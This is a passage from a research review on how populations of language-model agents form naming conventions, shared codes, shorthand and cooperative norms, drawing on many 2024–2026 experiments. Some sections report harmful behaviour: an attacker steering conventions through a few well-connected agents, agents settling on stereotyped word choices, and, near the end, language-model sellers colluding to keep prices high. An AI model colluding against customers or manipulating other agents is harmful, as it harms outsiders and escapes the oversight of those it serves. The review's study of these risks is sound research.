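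In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no detectable preference among ten letters in 2,000 first choices. They then ran 432 games with 16 agents, each of which could play only with the same three neighbors. When the network had long paths or tight clusters, the agents tended to keep using several competing letters. Longer memory made agents in these networks settle sooner, but often without all agreeing on one letter. In more evenly connected networks, longer memory made them settle more slowly.

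Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared two explanations for the agents' choices. Suppose an agent has played P three times and its partners have all played J. A player that learns only from its own rewards knows that P has failed but has no evidence about J. A player that predicts its partners from their recent choices will switch to J, a rule economists call fictitious play. Fictitious play described the agents well. It also fits how Llama-3.1 behaved after a mismatch, and it shows that agents can reach a convention without thinking about the population.

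None of these replications used the strongest models of 2026. They confirm that populations of language models often agree on a name. They also show that the agreement can come from a preference the models already share, and that results from one model or prompt may not carry over to another.

### Who can change the convention

Agents that agree on a name have fewer mismatched interactions, but the name they choose could harm people outside the group. Several of Flint and colleagues' word pairs concern race, gender or sexuality, and deployed agents could successfully coordinate on a stereotyped choice.

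Someone who controls a few well-connected agents can also change a convention to suit their own aims. Passaro and colleagues used the same probability tables to simulate up to 100,000 agents on networks. In networks of 10,000 where a few agents had many more connections than the rest, the median share of committed agents needed to replace a convention was 16% when they were placed at random, 35% when they had the fewest connections and 3% when they had the most. An attacker would not need to tamper with any other agent, and an operator could use the same positions to replace a harmful convention.

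## How agents build a shared code or shorthand

To build a code, agents have to give different signals different meanings, whereas in the naming game they only have to agree on one name for one thing. Researchers study this with the signaling game, which David Lewis introduced in the same 1969 book as his analysis of conventions. A sender sees an object and sends a signal that has no meaning at the start. A receiver uses the signal to try to pick the object, and both gain if the pick is right.

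Suppose the objects are a circle and a square, and the signals are X and Y. The sender happens to send X for the circle, and the receiver guesses correctly. If both repeat what worked, X comes to mean "circle", which leaves Y for the square. The opposite code would have worked just as well, so the result is a convention. Feedback can also reinforce an ambiguous code, because a sender that uses X for both shapes still earns a reward about half the time, when the receiver happens to guess right.

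### Signals that nobody uses

Before language models, researchers trained small neural networks on such games from random starting parameters. *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern version to a 2017 paper by Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni. Through reinforcement learning, these networks developed codes that worked but often had little systematic structure.

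In more complicated games, messages can seem meaningful without affecting the agent that receives them. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained networks on games in which each player chose a move and could also send messages. In some cases, an agent's messages predicted its own next move but had no effect on the other agent. The same network produces both the message and the move, so the two can be related even if the other agent ignores the message. Lowe and colleagues therefore distinguish positive signaling, where messages carry information about the sender, from positive listening, where they change what the receiver does.

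Researchers can measure both with mutual information, the number of bits that a message $m$ reveals about an action $a$:

$$I = \sum_{m,a} p(m,a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(m,a)}{p(m)\,p(a)}.$$

If $a$ is the sender's own next move, the result measures signaling. Lowe and colleagues measure listening by letting $a$ be the receiver's move and trying every possible message in the same situation. If messages X and Y are equally common, the result is 1 bit when the receiver always goes left after X and right after Y, and 0 when the receiver ignores the messages.

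They do this separately for each situation before averaging. If the receiver should copy the sender in half the games and do the opposite in the other half, X leads to left and right equally often overall. A measure that pooled all the games would then not show that the receiver is listening.

Simple signaling games mostly avoid this problem because, as Lazaridou and Baroni point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), the players can succeed only if they have a code.

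### Topographic similarity

A working code may be nothing more than a list with a separate entry for each object. In a compositional code, parts of the message stand for parts of the meaning, so a receiver can understand messages about objects it has never met. The usual measure of this is topographic similarity, which tests whether similar objects have similar messages:

$$\text{TopSim} = \rho\big(d(o_i, o_j),\; d(c(o_i), c(o_j))\big).$$

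Here $c(o)$ is the message the sender uses most often for object $o$. The first distance is the number of features in which two objects differ, and the second is the number of positions in which their messages differ. $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation between the two distances over all pairs of objects.

| Object | Structured code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | AC | AC |
| Red square | AD | BD |
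| Blue circle | BC | BC |
| Blue square | BD | AD |

These four objects form six pairs, of which four differ in one feature and two differ in both. In the structured code, each pair's messages differ in as many letters as its objects differ in features, so the similarity is 1. In the scrambled code, the two pairs that differ in both features have messages that differ in only one letter, while two of the other four pairs have messages that differ in both letters. The similarity is −0.5, although the code is just as unambiguous.

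Small codes can also score well by luck. Of the 24 ways to assign these four messages to the four objects, eight score 1, and the average over all 24 is 0. A high score is therefore less likely to be luck when there are many objects or when it recurs in repeated runs.

### Five kinds of memory

Talebirad and colleagues had two copies of the language model GPT-5.4 mini play a signaling game for 200 rounds. The game used eight objects, which were red or blue, circles or squares, and small or large. In each round, both agents saw four of them. The sender described one, the target, with a short string of letters, and the receiver tried to pick it out. Both then learned whether the receiver was right and what the target was. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

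Every agent saw its last 20 interactions, and four of the five conditions added another kind of memory. The table shows results for the last 50 rounds, averaged over three runs, with 27 possible messages.

| Added memory | Accuracy | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Shared table of pairings that had worked, compiled by the software | 82.7% | 0.00 |
| None | 66.0% | 0.35 |
| Private notebook, rewritten every round | 65.3% | 0.00 |
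| Private list of ten entries, edited one at a time | 52.7% | 0.18 |
| The same list plus a general note | 46.0% | 0.12 |

Agents with a shared table were the most accurate, even though their code had no compositional structure, because they could look up each message. Agents with no added memory had the most structured code, but three quarters of their objects shared their usual message with another object.

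Agents can be fairly accurate in this game even with an ambiguous code. If every message stood for exactly two objects, the wrong one would be among the other three candidates 3/7 of the time. A receiver that guessed between the two in those cases would still be right 79% of the time overall. Agents with 80% accuracy may therefore be using only four distinct messages.

The notebook was most useful when there were more messages than objects. With 25 possible messages, pairs with notebooks reached 86.7%, and pairs without them reached 74.7%. With only eight messages for eight objects, both kinds of pair averaged 54%. Some runs went fairly well, but others got stuck early. If a sender used one message for two objects, the agents could repair the code only if they both found the message left unused.

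With 64 possible messages, accuracy was 76% with notebooks and 58% without. In single runs at this capacity, agents without notebooks did no better when shown 40 past interactions instead of 20, while agents with notebooks reached 94% with only ten. So writing down conclusions seems to matter more than seeing a longer history, though the evidence comes from one small model and few runs. Notebooks also led some senders to keep reassigning messages that already worked, which made the receiver's notes wrong.

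Even the pairs that reached 86.7% had an average topographic similarity of only 0.10. Most notebooks listed whole messages. In one exception, the sender wrote that A meant red, C blue, D circle and E square.

The prompt included instructions for senders to develop consistent conventions, reuse the same code for the same object and give different objects different codes, and for receivers to learn those conventions. The effort to build a code was therefore not emergent. The choice of which message stood for which object was emergent, as was any compositional structure, because the prompt specified neither. Where structure appeared, the feature encoded in each position was also emergent and varied from run to run.

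### Codes between different models

Two copies of one model may agree because they respond in similar ways. Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, reduced this problem by using GLM-5 as the sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the receiver. Each object was a string of four letters from an alphabet of eight, and each message was a string of 12 binary symbols. The receiver chose among eight candidates.

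Each agent had its own optimizer, which read the agent's scored rounds and rewrote its prompt, while the models' parameters stayed fixed. The optimized prompts contained a compositional code in plain text, with three symbols for each letter. The agents reached 90.6% accuracy on objects that had not appeared during training, even without any memory of past rounds.

Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, but Anand and colleagues use a stricter baseline of 58.9%. A receiver could reach that accuracy without learning what any block of symbols means, because repeated letters produce repeated blocks, and this pattern alone rules out many candidates. Only higher accuracy suggests a shared code.

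The topographic similarity was 0.47, which is close to perfect for this kind of code. A perfect code scores only 0.50, because changing one letter can change one, two or three symbols. Scores from games with different message formats are not comparable.

The matching code seems to have depended on what the receiver saw in play. In a control run where the agents played without memory, the sender's prompt still ended up with a clear code, but the receiver's did not, and accuracy was 45%. This counts against the possibility that Claude Opus 4.8, which both optimizers used, simply wrote the same obvious code into both prompts.

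A harder version shows that agents can fail to find a code they are able to use. The messages were too short to give each letter its own block, so the pair needed a rule that turned the whole object into a single number. Their accuracy was only 11%, compared with 5% by chance. When the researchers gave the receiver the sender's rule, accuracy rose to 97%.

The receiver had too little evidence to find the rule by itself. Its memory held 19 rounds, with only about one success on average, and identifying the rule usually takes about three successes. Anand and colleagues then kept successes in memory longer, trained the sender first and penalized it for reusing messages. With these changes, some runs produced a working code.

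### How people shorten descriptions

Partners who already share a language can develop a shorthand. In a reference game, they repeatedly describe the same objects to each other, usually ones without standard names. Tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes, are a common choice. Someone might first describe a figure as "a person kneeling with both arms stretched out to the left" and a few rounds later as "the kneeler". Psychologists call such a temporary agreement between partners a conceptual pact.

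In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 agents and mixed pairs. The partners took turns describing ten tangrams and went through the full set five times. Both partners saw whether each choice was correct.

| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per message, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
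| Two GPT-5 agents | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |
| One person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 in the last block |

The GPT-5 pairs clearly learned from the game, and by the end they reused their earlier wording about twice as much as people did. They developed something like a shared vocabulary, but not a shorthand, because they hardly shortened their descriptions.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, found that pairs of GPT-5.2 agents did not develop a shorthand. In their game, one partner described 12 baskets over four rounds and the other put them in order. Accuracy rose from 80% to over 90% for pairs of people but fell from 92% to 77% for pairs of agents. The agents used about three times as many words as people in the first round and never became briefer. The describing agent sometimes took the baskets in the wrong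 order or described the wrong one.

In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), members of both teams then tried to explain the difference. They tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on the baskets, using both teams' styles of prompt. One prompt asked agents to be informative but concise. The other explicitly told them to shorten their descriptions over the rounds, as Jones and colleagues had done in a second experiment.

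With the general request, GPT-5.5 pairs used an average of 710 words per round. With the direct instruction to be brief, they used 76% fewer. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 used fewer than three words per basket and matched 97.5% of baskets correctly. Shortening of this kind is prompted rather than emergent. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as output format, so the instruction may not account for the whole difference.

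Accuracy was high under both prompts, so the earlier decline was not inevitable. One likely reason is that the new version kept the pictures from past rounds in the prompt, whereas agents in the earlier study could no longer see them. An old description is much less useful if the agent cannot see the picture it referred to.

### Why brevity needs a cost

Extra words take people time and effort, so they have a reason to be brief even when nobody asks. A language model has no comparable reason unless its training or instructions provide one, so reusing a long description that has worked before is a safe choice.

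Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, penalized longer descriptions during training. They simulated games between two models, a speaker that described an image and a listener that had to identify it. At each point in a game, they sampled four descriptions of the same image and trained the speaker to prefer the shortest one that led the listener to the right image over every description that was longer or had failed.

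This comparison rewards a speaker for short descriptions that work in the current round, not for using fewer words than in the previous one. Suppose two of the images show kites. In the first round, "the kite" may fail and "the red kite above the beach" succeed, so training favors the longer description. After a few rounds, training may favor "red kite" because earlier rounds have shown the listener which image it refers to. Descriptions gradually get shorter because the history grows, which makes this a better example of emergence than shortening on request.

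In games with human listeners, the trained model's descriptions became 41% shorter over the course of a game for photographs and 29% shorter for tangrams, and listeners' accuracy rose in both cases. When Vaduguru and colleagues trained a version by rewarding success alone, its messages grew 7% longer during a game. They also trained a version by rewarding brevity alone, and the accuracy of a simulated listener dropped almost to chance.

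Models can also learn to shorten their messages from human examples. For *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) found places in television scripts where a character mentioned something again in fewer words. They trained two small models to prefer the shorter later mention, while keeping first mentions detailed. In a game with household words instead of pictures, one model's messages shrank by 26% and the other's by 14%. Off-the-shelf models often made their messages longer as the game went on. The improvement carried over to a new task, but the models learned the habit from their training data.

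People do not always shorten their descriptions either. Hua and colleagues excluded the 35.5% of their human speakers who kept changing their wording, because these speakers had probably misunderstood the instructions. Vaduguru and colleagues also found people who never settled on a short description. Comparing models with an ideal human speaker can therefore exaggerate the difference between models and people.

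### Telling a convention from a shared prior

Two copies of a model may use the same words because of a shared prior, a tendency both had before they interacted, such as the preference for the letter A in the naming game.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested for this with pseudo-pairs. They matched a round from one pair of GPT-5 agents with a round from another pair that had the same target and came at a similar point in the game. The speakers in a pseudo-pair had both described the object before, but never to each other. If partners build their own vocabulary, real pairs should share more wording than pseudo-pairs.

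The agents did not develop a shared shorthand with their partners. On average, 97.9% of turns in real pairs contained an expression that both partners used, compared with 98.2% in pseudo-pairs. Among people, about one turn in five contained a shared expression in real pairs, and such turns were rare in pseudo-pairs. The agents still picked the right tangram in 95% of rounds. Wang and colleagues conclude that they succeeded through long descriptions rather than conceptual pacts.

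The result is good evidence that overlapping words do not demonstrate an agreement, but weaker evidence that the agents had no agreements, because the measure was already near its maximum. The agents' turns were about eight times as long as people's, so nearly any two descriptions of the same shape would share an expression. The agents also had little time to develop a shorthand, because their games ended early if one of them gave away the answer, and they described each tangram less than twice on average.

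Models with a shared prior can communicate without first agreeing on a code. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had a sender and a receiver each invent a code for the same ten flag images without showing it to the other. When both were copies of GPT-4o, the receiver picked the right flag up to 71% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Pairs of different models did about 30 percentage points worse. The copies had no history together, so they succeeded because they invented similar codes.

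The same study shows that limits on length strongly affect whether models invent words. In a game with no instruction to create a language, GPT-4o made up words such as "Surfdog" for 46% of flags and 14% of photographs when it could use only one word per image. When Carmeli and colleagues allowed two words, the rate fell to at most 1%. An invented word becomes a convention only if the partners come to rely on it.

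Improvement during a game is better evidence of learning than overlap is. A shared prior could explain why the GPT-5 pairs studied by Jones and colleagues began at 56%, compared with 10% expected by chance, but it does not explain their rise to 99%. Even so, the agents may have learned about the tangrams in general rather than reached an agreement with one partner.

Researchers could test whether a pair of agents has built its own convention by swapping partners halfway through the game. The new receiver would be another copy of the model that had played just as many rounds with a different partner. If the original pair had built its own convention, accuracy should fall after the swap and then recover. If accuracy stays the same, the pair's particular history was not necessary. Researchers should also run many pairs on the same objects, since different pairs could settle on different descriptions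 that work equally well.

### Why people and models fail to converge

Shared priors may also explain why mixed pairs did badly. In the tangram game, 68% of people's descriptions to other people compared the figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater. Only 5% of descriptions between GPT-5 agents relied purely on such comparisons, and most of the rest were geometric or a mixture of the two. A person who calls a figure "the ice skater" gets little help in settling on a shared name if their partner next describes it by listing its triangles.

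Jones and colleagues tested whether style was the whole problem by telling GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. In games with human partners, its messages became about as short as those between people, and 59% of participants thought their partner was human. Accuracy improved, but accuracy and reuse of earlier wording both stayed clearly below those of human pairs. Two GPT-5 agents with the same instructions were brief and very accurate, so the resulting shorthand worked better between copies of the model than with people.

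In the first basket study by Zeng and colleagues, accuracy fell most when GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person. It began at about 85% and dropped by roughly 15 percentage points per round. People rated these AI partners much lower than human ones, and some stopped asking for clarification after their questions failed to help. GPT-5.2 also did poorly with other companies' models. When it described baskets to Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%, though the researchers ran each cross-company pairing at most twice.

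The training experiments by Vaduguru and colleagues suggest that people and models can do better. Their speaker model had practiced only with simulated listeners, yet people understood its short descriptions. By the fourth repetition of a photograph, they were responding 52% faster. That game was easier than the others because it had only four images and the model always gave the descriptions, so it never had to adopt a label proposed by a person.

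## Cooperation and norms in social dilemmas

Partners who agree on a name or a code want the same outcome, so neither gains by abandoning the agreement. A social dilemma is harder because each agent gains by defecting, even if it has promised to cooperate, although all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

### A public goods game in numbers

The standard social dilemma for larger groups is the public goods game. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a language model play it. Each player receives 20 tokens and chooses how many to put into a common pool. The software multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players, including those who gave nothing. If all seven share one pool and player $i$ contributes $c_i$, that player ends up with

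$$\pi_i = 20 - c_i + \frac{1.6}{7}\sum_{j=1}^{7} c_j.$$

Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes all 20, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If one player gives nothing and the other six give everything, that player ends up with 47.4 and the others with 27.4 each. A contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to the player who gave it, so each player loses tokens by contributing, whatever the others do.

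### What can sustain cooperation

Repetition encourages cooperation because players can retaliate against a partner who defects. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 points if both cooperate, each gets 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, so they play five rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and never again, a player who always cooperates averages 10 points. A player who always defects gets 3 points in the first round and averages 4 over the rest, for a total of 7. With these point values, always cooperating against this partner scores at least as well as always defecting if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

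Reputation extends cooperation to strangers. Suppose a donor can give up $c$ to provide someone else with a benefit $b$, and donors help only people who have helped others. Helping is then worthwhile if $qb > c$, where $q$ is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record. If the benefit is twice what the donor gives up, donors need to know the record more than half the time. However, donors who help everyone do just as well as those who follow this rule while cooperation lasts, and if they become common, people who never help can prosper again. A more stable rule lets donors refuse to help someone with a bad reputation without harming their own, but others then need to know whom they refused.

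Punishment changes the payoffs directly. In the public goods game, a player who gives nothing gains 15.4 tokens compared with contributing everything. If each of the six other players can pay 1 token to take 3 from the free rider, and all of them do, the free rider loses 18 tokens and would have done better to contribute. But each punisher could save a token by leaving the punishment to the others, which creates a second social dilemma. One remedy is a metanorm, a norm about how to respond when someone breaks a norm. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) describes a metanorm of punishing people who fail to punish.

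Communication lets agents agree on a target and reassure each other, but talk alone does not change the payoffs. Selection over generations copies the strategies with the highest payoffs, so it favors cooperation only if cooperators already earn more than defectors, for example because others reward them.

### The donor game across generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) combined reputation with selection. Twelve copies of a model each wrote a one-sentence strategy and started with 10 units of a resource. They played 12 rounds in random pairs, alternating between donor and recipient. The recipient received twice what the donor gave up. Donors saw what share the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what share the recipient's partner in that round had given before that, and so on, up to three rounds back. The researchers arranged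 the pairs to avoid repeat meetings, so agents could not return donations directly.

After each game, the six agents with the most resources stayed, and six new ones wrote strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. Each run lasted ten generations, and each of three models had five runs. Cooperation became established in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Final resources declined in all five runs with GPT-4o, and several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved before collapsing. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to open with a gift of 40%, and one in the tenth with 62%. For GPT-4o, the corresponding figures were 20% and 6%.

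The successful Claude runs began with average gifts of 50%, 53% and 54%, and the failed runs began with 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs a minimum level of initial generosity. But if starting gifts made no difference, the three successes would still have the three highest starting averages one time in ten.

In another version, donors could spend some of their resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14.3% of encounters and ended up poorer. Claude agents did it in 0.06% of encounters, a handful of times across all the runs, yet their average resources were higher than without the option. The threat may have helped, but there were only five runs and their results varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

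These models are now old, and results with newer ones are less encouraging about reputation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. They told each model to maximize its own points, then added rules that can, in theory, sustain cooperation even among selfish players.

A mediator is a published plan that chooses moves for any player who delegates to it. For example, a mediator might cooperate only if every player delegates. A contract sets payments between players based on what each does. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

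| Rule added to the dilemmas | Equal mix of models | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

For the last column, the researchers simulated users switching to models that earned more. In the simplest version, a model that makes up 20% of the population and earns 10% more than average grows to 22% in the next step. This selection made cooperation nearly universal under repetition, but without added rules it removed the few cooperators. The gains over generations in the donor game therefore probably depended on agents treating generous partners better.

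Reputation worked poorly in these tests. Models usually defected against partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. This may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation over time, since partners lack a record only at the start. Extra information about earlier partners did not help, whereas Claude agents in the donor game had cooperated less when the researchers shortened the record to one round. The donor game also used copies of a single model that inherited advice, while Tewolde and colleagues mixed models with no shared history.

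### GovSim and the shared lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave agents more freedom to work out how to cooperate. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a resource for 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and fishing ends.

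If five agents each catch 10 tons a month from a lake holding 100 tons, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, so each agent can take 120 tons over the year. If each takes 12 tons a month instead, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40. Each agent then gets only 8 of the 12 tons it tries to take, which empties the lake and leaves each agent with a total of 32 tons.

Eight of the 13 models in the main results never kept a resource alive for the full year. GPT-4o did best, keeping it alive in 8 of 15 runs across three versions of the game. Overuse rose by about a fifth when Piatti and colleagues removed the conversations between agents for four of the better models. Average survival rose by four months when they told agents the current sustainable limit and warned them that the resource would shrink if everyone exceeded it. This was meant to make agents consider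 what would happen if everyone acted as they did, a form of moral reasoning. But it also gave them the result of a calculation that many models got wrong, so the improvement may have come partly from having the correct number.

The researchers also added a selfish newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents that had already played for three months. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then took less after the others discussed the problem. This resembles people enforcing a norm informally, but it was one example, and only about 1% of messages in the main experiment excused or punished anyone's behavior.

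### Elected leaders and self-made laws

Later versions of GovSim gave the agents institutions. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added an election before each harvest, in which four candidates proposed policies and the other agents voted. The study included 640 runs with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in groups of eight or 20. Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer.

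Voters mostly chose candidates who put the group first, but the researchers had written the candidates' values, from altruistic to competitive, into their prompts. In a group of eight, four members were candidates. Altruistic candidates took very small catches, so some of the benefit may have come from their restraint rather than their leadership. In one set of GPT-4o runs, groups lasted an average of 5.8 of six cycles under a permanent leader who valued the group, compared with 4.5 with elections. Groups with a permanent competitive leader lasted only 1.1 cycles, so the elections were most useful as protection against a bad leader.

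In a September 2026 test, agents also wrote the rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents propose laws written as short computer programs. A law could limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between members or expel someone. Software tested each proposal and showed the agents its immediate effects before they voted. Laws that won a majority ran automatically in every later round. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round and had to leave the game if it could not cover a shortfall from its savings.

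When fish were plentiful, 30 of 40 self-governed communities survived without anyone starving, compared with 21 of 40 ungoverned ones. The eight models came from four companies, and five of them did better with self-government. The p-value was 0.035 before correction for the study's six comparisons and 0.21 after, so the evidence is only suggestive. When the lake could not feed everyone, self-government made almost no difference. One of 40 governed communities survived intact, compared with none of the ungoverned ones.

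The agents proposed drastic remedies but rarely adopted them. Laws that would immediately expel a named member made up 16.9% of proposals, and only 1.6% of these passed. Rehm then had agents vote on variants of a single law. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would have to leave at once, and 55% when the expulsion would happen later and the preview showed no one leaving. Most voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion when explaining their votes, so they had not overlooked it.

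Extended reasoning and a treasury of 100 units each raised the survival rate under severe scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%. Every successful community with extended reasoning reduced its membership, whereas ten of the 11 successful communities with a treasury kept all five members because they passed laws to share the money. The treasury was therefore much better for the agents who would otherwise have lost their places.

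### Who gets punished

The software in Rehm's experiment enforced laws without requiring the agents to give anything up. Usually someone has to make a sacrifice to punish others, which is the problem metanorms are supposed to solve. Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, tested whether metanorms would emerge in discussions among seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent could take a test, worth about 50 points, or cheat for an average of 30 more. The scores revealed who had cheated. During the discussion, an agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another, so a single punishment took away three times the average gain from cheating.

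The paper's abstract describes agents forming a norm of punishing those who do not punish cheating, but the example in its results is nearly the reverse. In two of ten discussions among agents with high ratings for vengefulness and boldness, almost everyone cheated, and agents punished those who had punished cheats, judging that this disrupted order. The agents formed this norm without being asked to, but it protected cheating. The researchers had supplied the ratings, and groups with low vengefulness or low boldness seldom punished anyone.

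In the public goods experiment, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had agents choose between two groups in each of 15 rounds. Each group had its own pool, but only one allowed sanctions. Its members received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took away 3. The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment. The human figure for choosing the group with sanctions comes from the final rounds only.

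| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama agents contributed about as much as people but relied almost entirely on rewards. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, mostly contributed less than the other models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it.

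The 2026 results complicate that explanation. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defected in one-off dilemmas with or without extended reasoning, and in Rehm's experiment reasoning helped communities survive scarcity. Instructions may matter more. In the 2025 game, whose prompt gave them no goal, GPT-4o agents always contributed more than 5 tokens. When Tewolde and colleagues told GPT-4o to maximize its own points in a three-player public goods game with no added rules, it contributed nothing about 80% of the time. That game also lasted only one round, which may explain part of the difference.

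### What the experimenters supplied

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (November 2026) makes a general objection to experiments of this kind. A norm needs a stake, something that agents act as if they care about and that others can affect. In most of these experiments, the researchers provided the stake by defining payoffs, and they often told the agents to maximize them. Theories of cooperation already predict that agents who pursue such payoffs can sustain norms. On this view, the results show that models can sustain norms when given a reason to, but not which norms they would form on their own.

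The objection applies to some experiments more than others, as a list of what the researchers provided shows.

| Experiment | Supplied by the prompt or software | Left to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Donor game | Goal of maximizing units, doubling of gifts, recipients' records, survival of the richest half | How much to give, and to whom |
| Mixed-model dilemmas | Goal of maximizing points, payoffs, the type of added rule | Moves, and the terms of mediators and contracts |
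| GovSim | How the resource grows and collapses, monthly conversations; in one version, the sustainable limit | Catches and agreements |
| Elected leaders | Elections, candidates' values, reports on the harvest | Policies, votes and catches |
| Self-made laws | Food needs, majority voting, what a law may change | The content of the laws |
| Cheating and punishment | Payoffs, commands to cheat and punish, ratings for vengefulness and boldness | Whom to punish, and why |
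| Public goods with a choice of group | The game's name, payoffs, rewards and punishments | Contributions, choice of group and use of sanctions |

The objection applies most strongly to the experiments on leadership and cheating, because their prompts also specified the agents' values or temperament. Rehm's agents had the most freedom, since nobody told them which laws to pass. But laws that software enforces are not social norms in Bicchieri's sense, because an agent under an automatic catch limit doesn't need to expect anything of other agents.

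Payoffs alone do not explain how agents behave. Claude and GPT-4o agents received the same instructions in the donor game, but their behavior moved in opposite directions, so the difference must come from the models themselves. They may differ in how generous they tend to be or in what they learned about such games in training. *In Search of Machine Normativity* notes that human laboratory experiments also specify payoffs. However, researchers know much more about what people care about outside the laboratory than they know about models.

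The paper proposes three tests for a norm. First, behavior in the group should become more uniform. Second, the pattern should disappear when agents can no longer affect what the others care about, unless the group enforced it earlier and its members now follow it without enforcement. Third, different groups in similar conditions should be able to settle on different patterns.

The donor game comes closest to passing the test. Claude agents became more generous in some runs but not in others, and they cooperated less when the record was shorter. However, a full test would remove the record altogether, and a failure to cooperate is not clearly an alternative norm. GovSim agents overused the resource more when they could not talk, which suggests that conversation maintained their restraint. But conversation also helped them work out the sustainable catch, and even without it, agents who overfished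 could still reduce each other's future catches.

Researchers can leave out the score to see whether models still act as if something is at stake. In an experiment by Bito and colleagues, models voted in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer. Five of six models sided with their peers more often when votes were named instead of secret, or when the peers were colleagues they would keep working with. Models may have learned this conformity from text about people who worry about their standing. The peers were simulated, so the experiment didn't show a norm forming, but it is evidence of a social incentive that a norm could build on.

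### Cooperation that harms outsiders

Vallinder and Hughes warn that firms' agents could cooperate to manipulate prices. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 for a product, and customers buy from whoever charges least. If all three charge 15 and share the sales equally, each earns about 1.67 per round, or 16.7 over ten rounds. A seller that cuts its price to 14 earns 4 in that round, but if the others respond by cutting their prices to 10, it earns almost nothing afterward. While the price stays at 15, customers pay 50% more than they would if the sellers charged 10.

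Pricing programs learned to collude before language-model agents existed. *In Search of Machine Normativity* summarizes a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, in which programs trained by reinforcement learning set prices in a simulated market. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level, at customers' expense, and punished price cuts with temporary price wars. The final prices varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings. By the paper's three tests, these results are stronger evidence of a norm than most of the language-model experiments provide.

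*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar market with three language-model sellers. The product cost each seller 10, the lowest price won the sale, and the game lasted ten rounds. The prompts did not mention collusion, but the sellers could send each other messages. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more. One of five runs was collusive with basic instructions, none of five when the prompt also advised valuing long-term returns, and three of five when it added a patient, reward-seeking persona.

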